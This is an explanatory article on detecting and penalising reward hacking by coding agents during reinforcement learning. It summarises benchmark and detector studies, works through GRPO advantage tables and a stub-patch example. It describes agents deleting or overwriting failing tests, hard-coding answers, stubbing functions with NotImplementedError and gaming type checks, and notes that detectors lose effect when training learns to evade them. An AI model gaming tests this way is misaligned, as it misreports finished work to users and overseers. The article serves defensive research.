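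In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) tested how well judges detect reward hacks, using a benchmark called TRACE. It contains 517 records of coding sessions, 268 of which include a hack from one or more of 54 categories. Claude Opus 4.5 generated the sessions, with instructions to keep the hacks subtle, and three software engineers reviewed them. When judges read one session at a time, GPT-5.2 did best, scoring 45%. It scored 63% when it could compare several sessions.

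These figures are macro F1 scores, not the share of hacks that the judge caught. An F1 score combines the share of a judge's verdicts of one kind that are right with the share of such cases it finds, and macro F1 averages the scores for hacked and honest sessions. Flipping a coin would score about 50% on an evenly mixed set, so a judge reading single sessions did no better than chance by this measure. At least some of the low scores are due to caution, since Claude Opus 4.5 was never wrong when it reported a hack but reported very few.

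Deshpande and colleagues found that judges often excused a hack if the user in the session had accepted the result or the agent had openly described what it did. Judges also tended to treat degenerate solutions, such as hard-coded values, as poor engineering rather than reward hacking, even with a more specific prompt. A stub could easily get the same lenient treatment. Judges were better at naming test tampering than style manipulation, which includes gaming type hints.

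Asking a judge a factual question, such as whether the patch removes or disables anything the task requires, might therefore work better than asking whether the agent cheated. The audit by Li and colleagues showed that even a judge given the right answer can be too lenient.

GRPO already produces a group of rollouts for each task, so a grader can give a judge rollouts to compare without generating many more. But judges did worse on TRACE when hacks made up a larger share of the group, so a judge may be least reliable after a model has begun to stub most of its solutions.

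### Learning from attempts that fail

A trained detector can need much less compute than a judge. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to TRACE, trained detectors on 133,009 attempts by the model Qwen3-8B at programming problems. The model could edit the test file in some runs and only its solution in others. Some detectors use features of the finished files, and others use the model's internal activations, which are numbers it already computes as it writes.

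Jiang and colleagues found that detectors recognised attempted shortcuts better when trained on attempts rather than only on successful exploits. Suppose an agent deletes one failing test but another test still fails. The shortcut earns nothing, so a detector that learns only from successful exploits treats it as an example of what not to flag. The study measured the chance that a detector gives a shortcut a higher score than an honest attempt at the same problem, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On problems with editable tests, detectors trained on successful exploits reached between 0.13 and 0.65 at recognising attempted shortcuts, while those trained on attempts reached between 0.96 and 0.998.

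A detector for build rewards should also learn to flag the deletion of `invoice`, even when it leaves an import error in `shop.py` and the agent gains nothing from the check.

Their results also show that a structural comparison can miss shortcuts in the solution itself, such as hard-coded answers. A detector with 15 features of code structure scored 0.988 when the agent could edit the tests, but exactly 0.5 when it could not and the shortcuts were in the solution. Adding features that detect the visible test inputs and outputs in the code raised the second score to 0.973.

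### Penalties and screening

When a detector flags a rollout, the grader can subtract a penalty from its reward or screen it out, removing it from the group so that it doesn't affect the update.

Suppose a group of eight has one correct program and three shortcuts that pass every check, all with a reward of 1, and four honest failures with a reward of 0. The detector flags exactly the three shortcuts. GRPO then gives these advantages:

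| Treatment | Correct program | Shortcut | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Screening | +2.00 | no update | −0.50 |
| Penalty of 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Penalty of 2 | +1.89 | −1.13 | +0.38 |

Screening stops the update from reinforcing shortcuts, but only a penalty discourages them. A penalty of 1 makes a detected shortcut as bad as an honest failure. A penalty of 2 makes it worse, so the update slightly favours honest attempts that fail.

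Mistakes by the detector have different costs. If it wrongly flags the correct program too, screening leaves four failures and no signal, while a penalty of 2 gives the correct program an advantage of −1. If it misses one of the three shortcuts and the group has no correct program, screening leaves that shortcut as the only success and gives it a large positive advantage. A penalty has to be big enough to allow for such misses. When the detector catches a share q of the shortcuts and the penalty is λ, a shortcut earns 1 − qλ on average, which is below an honest failure only if:

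    λ > 1 / q

A detector that catches half of the shortcuts therefore needs a penalty of more than 2.

Experiments with a four-billion-parameter model that could overwrite its own tests are consistent with this. Penalties kept reward hacking low more reliably than screening did, but when the detector was inaccurate, they harmed the model's coding ability slightly more. Each setting had only three runs, and their results varied a lot.

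Jiang and colleagues varied the size of the penalty. The model earned 1 for passing the visible tests, minus λ times the detector's score, which lies between 0 and 1. The table gives results from one of their training set-ups.

| Penalty weight λ | Shortcuts among passing solutions | Honest passes among all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 23.1% |
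| 10 | 2.7% | 27.4% |

With the penalty weight λ at 0.5, even a shortcut detected with full confidence earns 0.5, which is more than an honest failure earns, so the penalty has almost no effect. Honest passes more than tripled under the strong penalty, so it did not make the model overly cautious.

The starting rate of cheating was unusually high because the prompt told the model to pass the tests by any means necessary. The shortcuts also targeted tests rather than static checks. An "honest" pass was not always correct. Under the strong penalties, only 16% to 17% of attempts were honest and also passed hidden tests.

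A detector can become less effective when it is used as a penalty in training. Any shortcut it misses keeps its full reward, so training makes the missed kinds more common, whether or not the model does anything like planning. Jiang and colleagues saw this with a detector based on word frequencies. By step 240, its score had fallen from 0.96 to 0.14, and shortcuts made up 46% of passing solutions. A penalty based on the full set of file features stayed effective over the same number of steps, but production runs can be far longer.

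A developer can keep a second detector out of the reward and use it only for monitoring. When the word-frequency detector failed, an activation-based detector that had played no part in that run still flagged 96% of the shortcuts. If the two detectors' results start to diverge, the developer can stop the run and read some of the rollouts.

### The defences on two patches

Two patches to `prices.py` show how these defences interact. Both repair `parse_price` and remove the unused import. One, the stub patch, replaces the body of `invoice` with `raise NotImplementedError`. The other repairs `invoice` and adds the line that sets `parse_price.currency`, with a narrow `# type: ignore[attr-defined]` comment and a reason for it. The existing tests still call only `parse_price` and `line_total`.

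| Defence | Stub patch | Patch with a justified suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's own configuration | Passes | Passes |
| Suppressions ignored | Passes | Fails with one error |
| Increase in hidden diagnostics | 0 | 1 |
| Comparison of function bodies | Flags `invoice` | Passes |
| Existing tests | Pass | Pass |
| New test that calls `invoice` | Fails | Passes |

A grader that used only its own configuration, ignored all suppressions and ran the existing tests would reward the stub and reject the legitimate patch. Measuring test coverage would not help, because the tests never run the body of `invoice`. They cover five of the six statements in `prices.py` whether the function works or raises an exception.

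Comparing function bodies is the first defence that catches the stub. A single test that expects `invoice("$2.50", "2")` to return "Total: 5.0" also catches it, and would catch a stub that returned some other text.

The grader needs to allow one hidden diagnostic for the honest patch to pass. It will do so automatically if the reference solution sets the same attribute. Otherwise, a small penalty on the increase in H is safer than a gate, and a judge or a person can check whether the export plugin really reads the currency. A test that runs the plugin would be better still, because it would fail an agent that deleted the line to avoid the penalty.
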